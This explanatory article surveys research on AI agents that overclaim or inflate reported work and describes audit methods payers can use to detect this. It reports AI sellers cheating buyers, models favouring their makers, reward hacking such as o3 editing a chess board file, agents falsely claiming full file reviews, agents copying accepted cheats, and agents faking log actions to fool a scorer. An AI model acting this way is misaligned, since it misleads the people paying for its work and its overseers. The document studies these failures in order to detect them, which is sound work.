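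Repeat business didn't stop AI sellers from cheating when they had a selfish objective or none at all. Erlei and Meub ran markets for 16 rounds, and competition brought prices down until almost every buyer took part, but these sellers went on cheating. In some markets, buyers could recognize a seller who had let them down and go elsewhere. This somehow left buyers worse off when sellers were selfish ($55 per group instead of $160), but better off when sellers had no objective ($184 instead of $103). The AI buyers mostly looked at the price and gave little attention to the seller's incentives, so they may be a poor guide to how a careful human customer would respond.

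GPT-5.1 sellers with the total-payoff objective were honest, but they set their prices so low that they lost an average of $60 over the 16 rounds. No company could sustain such losses, so an operator that wants an honest agent would also have to stop it from underpricing the work.

Models may be less honest in this game than they would be in ordinary use. Both studies told the model to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy, and they called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" to avoid moral language. People who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie on invoices, and the same may be true of a model that treats the prompt as a game. The results for sellers with no objective are therefore weak evidence of how a bookkeeping agent with ordinary instructions would behave. The effect of changing the objective is better supported, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

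### A reward doesn't buy better work

If models wanted the money, they should also try harder for it. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight kinds of puzzle, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Some prompts offered $0.50 per correct answer, and others specified no payment. Accuracy was 68.6 percent with the offer and 68.1 percent without it, a difference well within chance. Telling the models to act as human participants didn't make them respond to money either.

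Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort to hold back, because the promise of pay doesn't change how it computes an answer. That explanation is too strong. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models can write better or worse depending on the prompt. (This is a different Zhou from the one who ran the confidence test.)

The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94 percent of the choices that had not been used to build them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes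 near the top of its ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other models judged the writing without seeing the prize.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, even when the prize was 1,000 human lives. Telling the models that the competition was important and that they had to perform well produced better work in 25 of the 28, and that work won 76.8 percent of comparisons. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could tell when they did.

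These results are compatible with the ones on confidence. Writing a better grant abstract takes skill and usually more words, but typing 0.9 instead of 0.7 takes no extra effort. The incentives also differed. Belotti's prompts already included a request for the most accurate answer possible, so rewarding accuracy added little. In the selection test, a higher number would win under the payoff rule, and the model could treat that as a hint about what to write.

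A stated payoff most likely works as a kind of instruction. A prompt about maximizing profit casts the model as a seller, which is a familiar role, and the model can report a higher number by playing that role without wanting the fee. If so, removing the payoff from the prompt should remove much of the effect, although a habit of overreporting success learned in training would remain.

### Do models favor the company that made them?

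A model could also favor a company even when no one mentions payment. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty* by asking 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts and had other models score how favorable each answer was. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Finke and Casper measured partiality, the extra favor a company's model shows when it discusses that company. A model might go easy on its maker's scandals because it goes easy on everyone, or because the scandals were minor, so they adjusted for how favorable each model was in general and how favorably models treated each story. A score of 1 would mean entirely favorable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavorable ones about other companies, and 0 would mean no difference.

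Models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. All four results are far too consistent to be chance, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's are small. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no detectable partiality.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave one of the most favorable answers, about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. The model called the delay a matter of service quality and advised the user to keep the subscription. Finke and Casper picked this example because it was extreme. Most of the bias they measured would be invisible in a single conversation.

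The results don't show where the bias comes from. A company may have trained for it, or it may be a side effect of training on text written by the company's own employees. A third possibility is that the model itself developed a goal of protecting its maker. At all four companies, the newest model was the least biased. That could be progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

The models that scored the answers showed no sign of favoring their own makers, but they had no information about which company's model had written each answer. The result is therefore only mildly reassuring for companies that use one model to check another's work.

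*Value Leakage* (2026) had models read a post and estimate the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) by 2035. The post sometimes carried the name of an AI company. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same probability whether or not the post carried OpenAI's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 percent lower when the post carried Google's name, a bias against its own maker.

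Both studies are about the model's developer, but the importer's bill benefits the operator, a bookkeeping-software firm. A model that favored its developer would have no obvious reason to print "level 4" to benefit that firm. Fin would be a better case to study, because the company that trained its model also collects the 99 cents.

### The test that is still missing

None of these experiments shows a deployed model inflating a number because its operator would profit. To test this directly, researchers could freeze a finished job, as Zhou and colleagues did, and ask the agent to rate its difficulty several times. The prompt would stay the same except for one sentence about the operator's prices, and it would not tell the agent to maximize anything. In one version the operator would earn more from a high rating, in another from a low one, and in a third the price would be fixed.

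If the ratings rose in the first version and fell in the second, the operator's profit would be the only remaining explanation. If they rose in both, the model might just be reacting to any mention of money. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with prompts that companies actually use, since a sentence about prices may have less effect among several pages of other instructions.

The strongest evidence so far is that profit could change a model's report through the prompt. The operator writes the prompt, so the importer would learn more by asking to see it than by asking whether the model is loyal.

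## What does inflated reporting share with specification gaming?

An agent would keep the habits it picked up in training even if its prompt no longer included prices. Researchers have long studied such habits as specification gaming, which means satisfying the measure of a goal without achieving the goal itself.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a well-known example, a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Palisade told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play, but in 88 percent of its runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. Someone who tells a model to win at chess presumably wants it to play chess, but editing the file is easier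 than beating Stockfish, and the file records only where the pieces are.

The same thing happens in training, where researchers call it reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The US standards agency, NIST, warns that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or the model may learn an unintended solution that scores well.

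### From reward to revenue

The importer's contract has the same structure as a training task:

| Training | The importer's contract |
|---|---|
| Reward | Revenue |
| Grader | Payer |
| Proxy: the tests pass | Billed number: "resolved" |
| Goal: the software works | Goal: the bills match the payments |

Inflated reporting and specification gaming both exploit a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for something hard to observe. In specification gaming a grader rewards the proxy, and in inflated reporting a buyer pays for it, because checking the real goal would be impractical. The number can then be raised without doing more of the work, as when the seller of an AI support agent counts a customer who stops replying as a solved case.

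According to the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an agent that earns an unchecked bonus for success should always report success. The model also predicts what happens to the work. In simplified form:

payoff = bonus × reported success − cost of effort

If the agent reports success whether or not it succeeds, and nobody checks, effort raises costs without raising pay. Suppose the importer pays $60 for a "resolved" reconciliation. Careful work costs $20 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Without checks, careless work nets $60 and careful work $40. If the importer checks every job and pays only for real successes, careless work nets $18 on average and careful work $34. An unchecked bonus therefore pays for failures and makes them more likely.

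This formula describes a company better than it describes a model, since nobody pays the model. For a model to behave this way, something in its training has to reward that behavior, as a bonus would.

### Checking reports against logs

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents report work they haven't done when the prompt offers them no reward for doing so. Its test, OverclaimBench, consists of five review jobs: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the setup of a computer network, deciding whether payments software is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each job contains one to four planted defects, such as code that stores customers' full card numbers.

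The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to state what its review had covered. The files for each job fit within the context window of each of the eight commercial models, so lack of room can't explain gaps in their reviews. Twelve models did each of the five jobs 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers compared each report with the agent's activity log. They used a generous standard, counting a file as read if the log contained even one line found only in that file. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the list of unread files and judged whether the report disclosed the gap. Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 19.6 percent disclosed it. Another 52.8 percent falsely claimed a complete review, and 27.5 percent didn't mention the gap, so 80.4 percent misled the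 reader.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. If the operator charged $1 per proof, that report would have supported a $240 bill for $1 worth of reading.

The models misled their readers in different ways:

| Share of all runs | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
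| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok looks the most honest if only false statements count, but much worse if omissions count too. Omissions can be just as misleading. On one job, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" without mentioning that it had never opened 85 of them.

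These figures also give a rough estimate of how often a claim of full coverage is false. There were 409 false claims of a complete review and 366 runs in which the agent had read something from every file. Even if the agent also claimed a complete review in all 366, 53 percent of such claims would be false, so on jobs like these a payer would be right slightly more often by disbelieving "I reviewed every file" than by believing it.

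The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read from every file. Most of this difference came from the unread files. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had read all the evidence, and 1.8 percent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers knew that someone still had to check what the agents hadn't read.

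The judge was fairly reliable. When the researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict each time for 91 percent of them, and most disagreements were over whether a report contained a false claim or only an omission.

The bigger limitation is the choice of jobs. Smyth and colleagues made them long and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The 67.9 percent rate therefore applies to tedious reviews of hundreds of files. A year of supplier bills is closer to that than a single email is, but the importer shouldn't assume that her agent has the same rate.

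Dividing the reading helped, though less than it might appear. In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that each do part of the job. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 percent to 93.8. Smyth and colleagues stress this rise, but a payer will care more about the share of all reviews that were misleading, which fell from 46 percent to about 31.

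### How training could teach overclaiming

A grader that sees only the final report can accidentally reward overclaiming. It may score "I read all 200 files and found two problems" above "I read 120 of the 200 files and found two problems", even if the agent read 120 files both times.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure.

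The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In OverclaimBench, they still claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs and were misleading in some way in 93.6 percent. They might have done worse without the change, so these figures don't prove that it failed. But a model may learn to admit that a job is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped half of a possible one.

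Another explanation doesn't require a grader that can be fooled. If the training tasks were short, the model may always have done all the work it reported. The rules "do the work, then report it" and "report it" would then have earned the same scores, so training would not have favored either. The difference would appear only later, on a job long enough that doing the work took much more effort than reporting it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Smyth and colleagues suggest both explanations but tested neither.

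A grader that accepts reports too readily needs access to the log as well as the report, but if the tasks were too easy, a better grader won't help until the developer adds longer ones.

An AI can fool even a grader with access to the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to game a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents expected the scorer to read their logs, and METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs.

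### Some models cheat much more than others

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

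| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating at this scale is therefore avoidable in AI agents. The operator chooses the model, so it also chooses, knowingly or not, how much cheating its customers are exposed to.

A low cheating rate in Gray Swan's test doesn't guarantee accurate reports, because the test covers a wider range of behavior. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A payer who checked only the amount of space freed would have found nothing wrong, because that number was accurate, whereas in an overclaim the number itself is false. OpenAI's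 models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, but the company's older GPT-5.6 models were among the worst in OverclaimBench at disclosing gaps.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its tests of what models can do, and warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model can appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the task. Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. In one set of hacking tasks, all five models cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

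A payer's approval can also encourage cheating without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Rejection had a limited effect, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

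The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no earlier submissions to look at. There, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't. Vaid studied test-passing, not billing. Still, if the importer's operator lets its agents read one another's finished cases, they could start copying a single careless "resolved" that a customer paid for.

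### An honest model and a selective operator

An operator can inflate a number even if its model is perfectly honest. Suppose the operator asks the model to estimate the percentage of time saved on a job, using five differently worded prompts. Each prompt gives unbiased estimates, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The operator then reports the highest of the five estimates.

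The highest estimate is usually one whose error happened to be positive. On average it will be too high by:

overstatement = 10 × 1.163 ≈ 11.6 points

The number 1.163 is the average value of the highest of five random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. More prompts make the overstatement larger, although each extra one adds less:

| Prompts tried | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
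| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 20 | 18.7 points |

If a job would have taken ten hours without AI and actually took six, the saving is 40 percent, and at $50 per hour saved the correct charge is $200. An operator that reports the highest of five estimates will charge $258 on average, because always picking the highest turns random error into bias. Over a thousand such jobs, it overcharges by about $58,000. With a single prompt, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would be off by around $1,600 in either direction.

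The importer would have trouble finding this in the records, because the model did give the reported estimate in answer to a fair question, and the other four don't appear on the invoice. If the operator had averaged all five, the result would have been unbiased, with a typical error of only 4.5 points. So asking five times may be good practice or a way to overcharge, depending on what the operator does with the answers.

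Five prompts to the same model will probably share some of their errors, which reduces the overstatement. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the overstatement falls by half, to 5.8 points. It also depends on whether the operator makes a new selection for each job. If the operator picks one unbiased prompt because of a few lucky results and then keeps it, later estimates will be right on average. But if the prompt asks about a careful newcomer instead of an experienced bookkeeper, the estimates will stay too high for as long as the operator uses it.

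This arithmetic is not evidence that any operator inflates its reports, but inflation could happen without a dishonest employee. A product team might try several prompts, notice that customers renew more often when the dashboard shows larger savings, and keep the prompt that does best. This process resembles reinforcement learning, which also tries variations and keeps the ones that score well. The team could choose a model or a definition of "resolved" the same way.

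### Where the comparison breaks down

A company that inflates its numbers has signed contracts and can lose customers or a lawsuit, whereas a model that fools its grader in training has no such obligations or risks. The company's managers also know what the importer meant by "resolved", so if they exploit a loose definition, they can't plead ignorance as a developer can about a side effect of training. The importer, unlike an automatic grader, can become suspicious and renegotiate.

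These pressures are real, but they depend on somebody discovering the failure. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* illustrates this with a longer relationship in which the customer stops paying bonuses after a failure. An agent that values future work enough will then make an effort even when a single job wouldn't justify it. But the threat takes effect only after the customer observes a verified failure, so an agent keeps its good reputation if the customer only ever sees "resolved".

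The comparison also fails in the other direction, because a habit learned in training can cost the operator money. Suppose the bookkeeping firm charges a flat monthly fee and promises to correct mistakes for free. Its agent reports that it has matched all twelve months of bills, though it opened only seven. The firm earns nothing extra from the false report, and when the importer's accountant finds the gap, the firm has to pay an employee to finish the job. A company that used its own agent to approve payments software could lose far more if the agent skipped the file with the card numbers.

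In these cases the agent overclaims, but this isn't inflation because the error works against the operator. If the firm charged for each month matched, the same report would raise the bill. Moving to a flat fee would remove the operator's reason to prefer the false report, but the model might still produce it. Retraining could stop the model from overclaiming, but it wouldn't stop an operator from asking five times and keeping the highest answer.

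## How can a payer tell inflation from honest error?

A payer can't tell inflation from honest error by looking at one invoice. If the furniture importer's agent reports six hours saved on a job that saved four, the model may have misjudged the work, training may have taught it to overstate, or the operator may have asked five times and kept the highest answer. The invoice looks the same in every case. Over many jobs, though, a payer can measure how much the reports overstate the savings on average, which determines the refund. The payer can also test whether the error changes when the financial incentives change. An honest misjudgment should be the same size whoever gains from it, so this test helps to show what needs fixing.

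### Check a random sample

The most dependable method is a reference sample. The importer has too few jobs for one, so suppose a retail chain uses the same agent for 10,000 small reconciliations a year and pays $50 for each hour saved. The agent reports an average of 1.5 hours, which makes the bill $750,000. The chain could check it like this:

1. Wait until all the reports are in, then draw 200 jobs by lot.
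2. Have an outside bookkeeper redo each one without AI, and time the work.
3. Subtract the time the chain's own staff spent on the job with the agent. This gives the true saving.
4. Subtract the true saving from the reported one, and average the 200 differences.

Suppose the reports turn out to be 0.4 hours too high on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 hours. Then:

corrected average = 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 hours

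95% margin of error = 1.96 × 1.2 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.17 hours

The true average is probably between 0.93 and 1.27 hours, so the bill should have been about $550,000, give or take $83,000. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a $200,000 gap. If each job takes an hour and a half by hand and a bookkeeper costs $50 an hour, the check costs $15,000.

The margin of error depends on how many jobs are checked, here 200, and hardly at all on the total of 10,000. A chain with a million jobs would also need about 200 checks for the same precision, but halving the margin would take 800 checks.

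Survey statisticians have long used this subtraction, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned it into a general method. They had in mind a scientist with a few laboratory measurements and a great many computer predictions, for example of the shapes of proteins. If she treats the predictions as measurements, their bias ends up in her results. If she throws them away, she loses whatever they got right. Prediction-powered inference keeps the predictions and uses the measured cases to estimate how wrong they are:

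estimate = average of all predictions − average error in the measured cases

The same idea works for medians, other percentiles and regression coefficients, though it takes more mathematics. It requires no assumptions about the system that made the predictions, so a payer can apply it to reports from a model she can't inspect and doesn't trust.

Biased reports are still worth having. Suppose the true saving varies from job to job with a standard deviation of 2 hours. If the chain ignored the reports and averaged the 200 measured savings, its margin would be 0.28 hours instead of 0.17, and it would need 556 checks to match the smaller margin. Very erratic reports, however, make the estimate less precise. If the differences had a standard deviation of 3 hours, the corrected figure would have a margin of 0.42 hours, compared with 0.28 without the reports. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the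 method, avoids this by calculating from the data how much weight to give the predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of checks, and warns that people who treat predictions as true measurements plan for too few.

This depends on how the payer picks the jobs to check. If the operator learns in advance which 200 the chain will check, it can be careful with those and careless with the rest. Checking only suspicious reports is also a mistake, because their average error is a poor estimate of the error in the others.

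The payer also has to be careful about basing the chance of a check on the size of a report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose how to report the factors behind an answer, with the expected payoff of each choice spelled out. The models overwhelmingly suppressed what they should have reported when the chance of a check was proportional to the report, but overwhelmingly chose the truth when it didn't depend on the report. They chose the truth much less often when given only a description of the rule, without the payoffs. An operator whose large claims attract checks could split one 100-hour claim into fifty two-hour claims.

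It is still useful to check large claims more often, because a random sample can miss them. If one job in 500 carries an extra 100 hours, those jobs add 0.2 hours to the average, but a random sample of 200 has a 67 percent chance of containing none of them. The chain can check every very large claim and a random share of the rest, as long as it weights the results so that a checked job that had a 2 percent chance of being checked counts as 50 jobs. Zhou and colleagues use the same weighting in their proposed payment scheme, which fixes the chance of a check before any agent reports.

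A payer also can't simply apply a correction from one kind of record to another. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, adapted METR's method of estimating human working time to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. METR's AI judge had read full transcripts of the work, while Epoch's read only the code changes and some details about them. Epoch therefore cautions that METR's check of its judge against human estimates doesn't apply to Epoch's numbers. The retail chain would need a new sample if the model or prompt changed, or if it began sending the agent a different kind of job.

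### When the error depends on the size of the job

Subtracting 0.4 hours from every report gives the right total but silly results for some single jobs, since a report of 0.3 hours would become a loss of 0.1 hours. The total will also be wrong next year if the mix of jobs changes, because models tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

It helps to work with the estimated time without AI, before subtracting anything, and to use logarithms, so that "twice too long" counts the same for a short job as for a long one:

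log(true time) = *a* + *b* × log(reported time)

The payer fits *a* and *b* to the checked jobs. If *b* is 1, every report is typically off by the same factor. If *b* is above 1, the reports are bunched too closely together. For example, if a model reports 20 minutes for every 10-minute job and five hours for every 10-hour job, *b* is about 1.5. A report of one hour then corrects to 53 minutes, and a report of two hours corrects to two and a half hours.

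Fitting one line to all jobs can mislead a payer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted lines relating the time agents worked to the time users had requested. Across all tasks, the slope for Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.59, where 1 would mean that doubling the request doubled the work. Within a single task it was only 0.24, so a request 16 times longer produced just 1.9 times as much work. The overall slope was higher because the longer requests were for tasks that take longer anyway. A payer who fits one line to both quick matches and year-end reconciliations could get a correction that is wrong for both.

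A line fitted to logarithms also understates totals, because it gives the time for a typical job, while a few long jobs account for much of the hours. If the true times scatter around the line by about a factor of two, the true total will be about 27 percent higher than the sum of the corrected times. So the payer should use the line to correct single jobs, then measure the average remaining error and subtract that too. She should measure it on checked jobs that she didn't use to fit the line, because a line fits the data it came from better than it fits new data.

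### Change who profits

A reference sample can prove that reports are too high, but not why. To find out why, the payer needs estimates of the same records under different payoffs.

Suppose the agent rates the difficulty of 300 finished jobs twice, once under a contract that pays by difficulty level and once under a flat fee. Outside bookkeepers rate the jobs as well, without seeing the agent's ratings:

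| Who rated the jobs | Average level |
|---|---|
| Outside bookkeepers | 2.7 |
| Agent, flat fee | 2.9 |
| Agent, paid by level | 3.4 |

When the level sets the price, the agent's ratings are 0.7 too high, compared with 0.2 under the flat fee. The other 0.5 appears only when a higher level raises the price. The payer has overpaid for the full 0.7 and can ask for all of that money back. But retraining or a simple correction may fix the 0.2, while the 0.5 is a reason to change the contract or the prompt.

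Ratings also vary between identical runs, so the flat-fee version needs to be repeated to measure that variation, like the neutral repeat Zhou and colleagues used. With only five jobs, most of the differences a payer sees will be random variation.

Most customers can't edit their operator's prompt, but they can open two accounts, one billed at a flat fee and one billed by level, and send copies of the same job through both. Researchers in Austria used a similar method when they took computers to repair shops and told only some of the shops that an insurer would pay. Because the two-account test uses the ordinary service, it can also catch practices that a test of the model alone would miss, such as keeping the highest of five estimates for customers who pay by the hour.

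However, the operator may also do the work differently for the two accounts, for instance by giving flat-fee customers a cheaper model. The ratings could then differ because the work did, so the customer should compare the work received as well as the numbers on the bill.

Passing this test doesn't show that an agent reports accurately either. A model that learned in training to call every job a success will do so under any contract. The reviewing agents that claimed to have read hundreds of unopened files were not rewarded for the claim, so a changed-stakes test would not have caught them.

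### Ask a model with no stake

A payer could also give the records to a model from another company and compare the two estimates. This is cheap, and the second company earns nothing from a high estimate.

Two models can be wrong in the same way. They learned from much the same text about how long work takes people, and graders may have rewarded both for sounding confident. They also read the same incomplete record. METR's AI judge, for example, mostly overestimated, although its maker had no stake in the result.

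Suppose a job saved four hours, the operator's agent reports six, and the outside model estimates five and a half. A payer who trusts the outside model will conclude that the bill is half an hour too high, when it is two hours too high. If the outside model had estimated six, she would have found no overcharge.

She can learn more by running the comparison on flat-fee jobs too. If the jobs are similar, but the agent's estimates exceed the outside model's by half an hour on flat-fee jobs and by two hours on jobs billed by the hour, a shared bias can't explain the extra hour and a half, though she still won't know the true saving.

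### Plant jobs with known answers

The payer can slip in jobs that her own accountant has already worked through, including some that are impossible, such as a reconciliation with three months of bank statements missing. An agent that reports that job as "resolved" is wrong, however the word is defined. Arghal and colleagues used a related technique when they told the agent its true chance of success.

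Planted jobs are weaker evidence than a random sample because somebody had to invent them. They may be tidier or harder than real jobs, so their failure rate may differ from that of the billed jobs. A model may also recognize a test and behave better. Old jobs from the payer's files, with the names and amounts changed, are harder to recognize as tests than invented ones.

Even if an agent reports failure on all 60 impossible jobs, its true rate of false claims on jobs like these could be nearly 5 percent. But a single false "resolved" is solid evidence that the agent can make false claims, so even a handful of planted jobs can be useful, and a business as small as the furniture importer may not be able to run more.

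### Look for bunching and jumps

Tests that use only the existing reports are the easiest to run but also the weakest, because there is usually a possible honest explanation for any pattern they find.

Suppose the agent scores difficulty from 0 to 100, and the price rises from $20 to $40 at a score of 60. If the scores are honest, the number of jobs at each score should change gradually around 60, so roughly as many jobs should score 55 to 59 as 60 to 64. If 600 jobs score between 55 and 64, the upper band would seldom hold more than about 325 by chance. If the payer finds 390 there and 210 below, something may have raised about 90 scores to 60 or above, costing her an extra $1,800.

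Jobs may cluster at a score of 60 for other reasons, though, because models often give round numbers and a scoring guide may put a real boundary there. The payer can check by moving the price threshold to 65. If the cluster moves to 65 too, round numbers aren't the reason. Bunching tests also miss an agent that adds ten points to every score, since that shifts the whole distribution and leaves it smooth.

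A payer can also look for inflation when the operator changes its prices. Suppose the operator doubles the fee for level 4 in March, and the share of jobs at level 4 or above rises from 30 to 42 percent among customers on the new price. Among customers whose older contracts keep the old fee, it rises from 30 to 33 percent. A model update or a busy season would probably have affected both groups, so about nine points of the rise appear to be linked to the new price. The San Francisco study of AI scribes used the same subtraction.

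The comparison can fail if customers respond to the price too. Those who now pay more for difficult jobs may do some of them in-house, which would hide inflation by lowering the true difficulty of the jobs they still send. The jump also has to be visible, and Zendesk's chart showed none because the company had recalculated its past rates. A payer who wants to use this test has to keep copies of the original reports.

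She can also check whether anything else rose with the number, as the insurers' researchers did when they compared anemia diagnoses with transfusions. For the bookkeeping agent, she could compare the difficulty level with the number of bills per job and the share of bills that didn't match at first. If the average level climbs from 2.8 to 3.6 while the other two measures stay flat, she has reason to ask the agent or its operator for an explanation.

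Such measures track the real work only loosely. When METR compared one employee's estimated working time per day with the lines of code they committed (saved to the project), the code accounted for about 46 percent of the variation. A payer can therefore conclude little from a mismatch on one job or one day, but more from a relationship that held for a year and then broke down when the prices changed.

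### Hours saved need work done without AI

The retail chain could check its hours because an outside bookkeeper can redo a reconciliation. Much other work can't be checked this way, because it depends on what the people doing it know, and nobody can do the same job fresh twice. The alternative is a randomized trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. This order matters because people who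 already know they will have AI may pick different tasks or split them up differently. The forecasts also let the researchers adjust for each task's difficulty.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Over 246 tasks, AI made the work take 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

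The programmers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between the speedup they felt and the times they recorded still matters. Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without. A programmer who believes AI cut the time by 20 percent will conclude that the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes, and report half an hour saved when she lost 19 minutes. She isn't lying, and she gains nothing from the error. An operator could collect such answers from a customer's own staff and put them on a dashboard in good faith.

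User surveys don't give a payer a reliable figure to check an AI's self-report against. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that people often answer such questions by thinking about speed, and expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the real savings were probably larger and calls its data an unreliable signal, because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

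Some programmers refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and four others that take two hours either way. All five take ten hours with AI and 28 without it, a saving of 64 percent. If she keeps the big task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

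METR had also cut the pay for its trial from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. These problems will get worse as AI improves, and most of them make the savings look too small. A payer can't use a trial with these flaws to prove that an operator's figure is too high.

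METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back awkward tasks. But the design compares two models, so it doesn't show a payer how much time either saves over working without AI.

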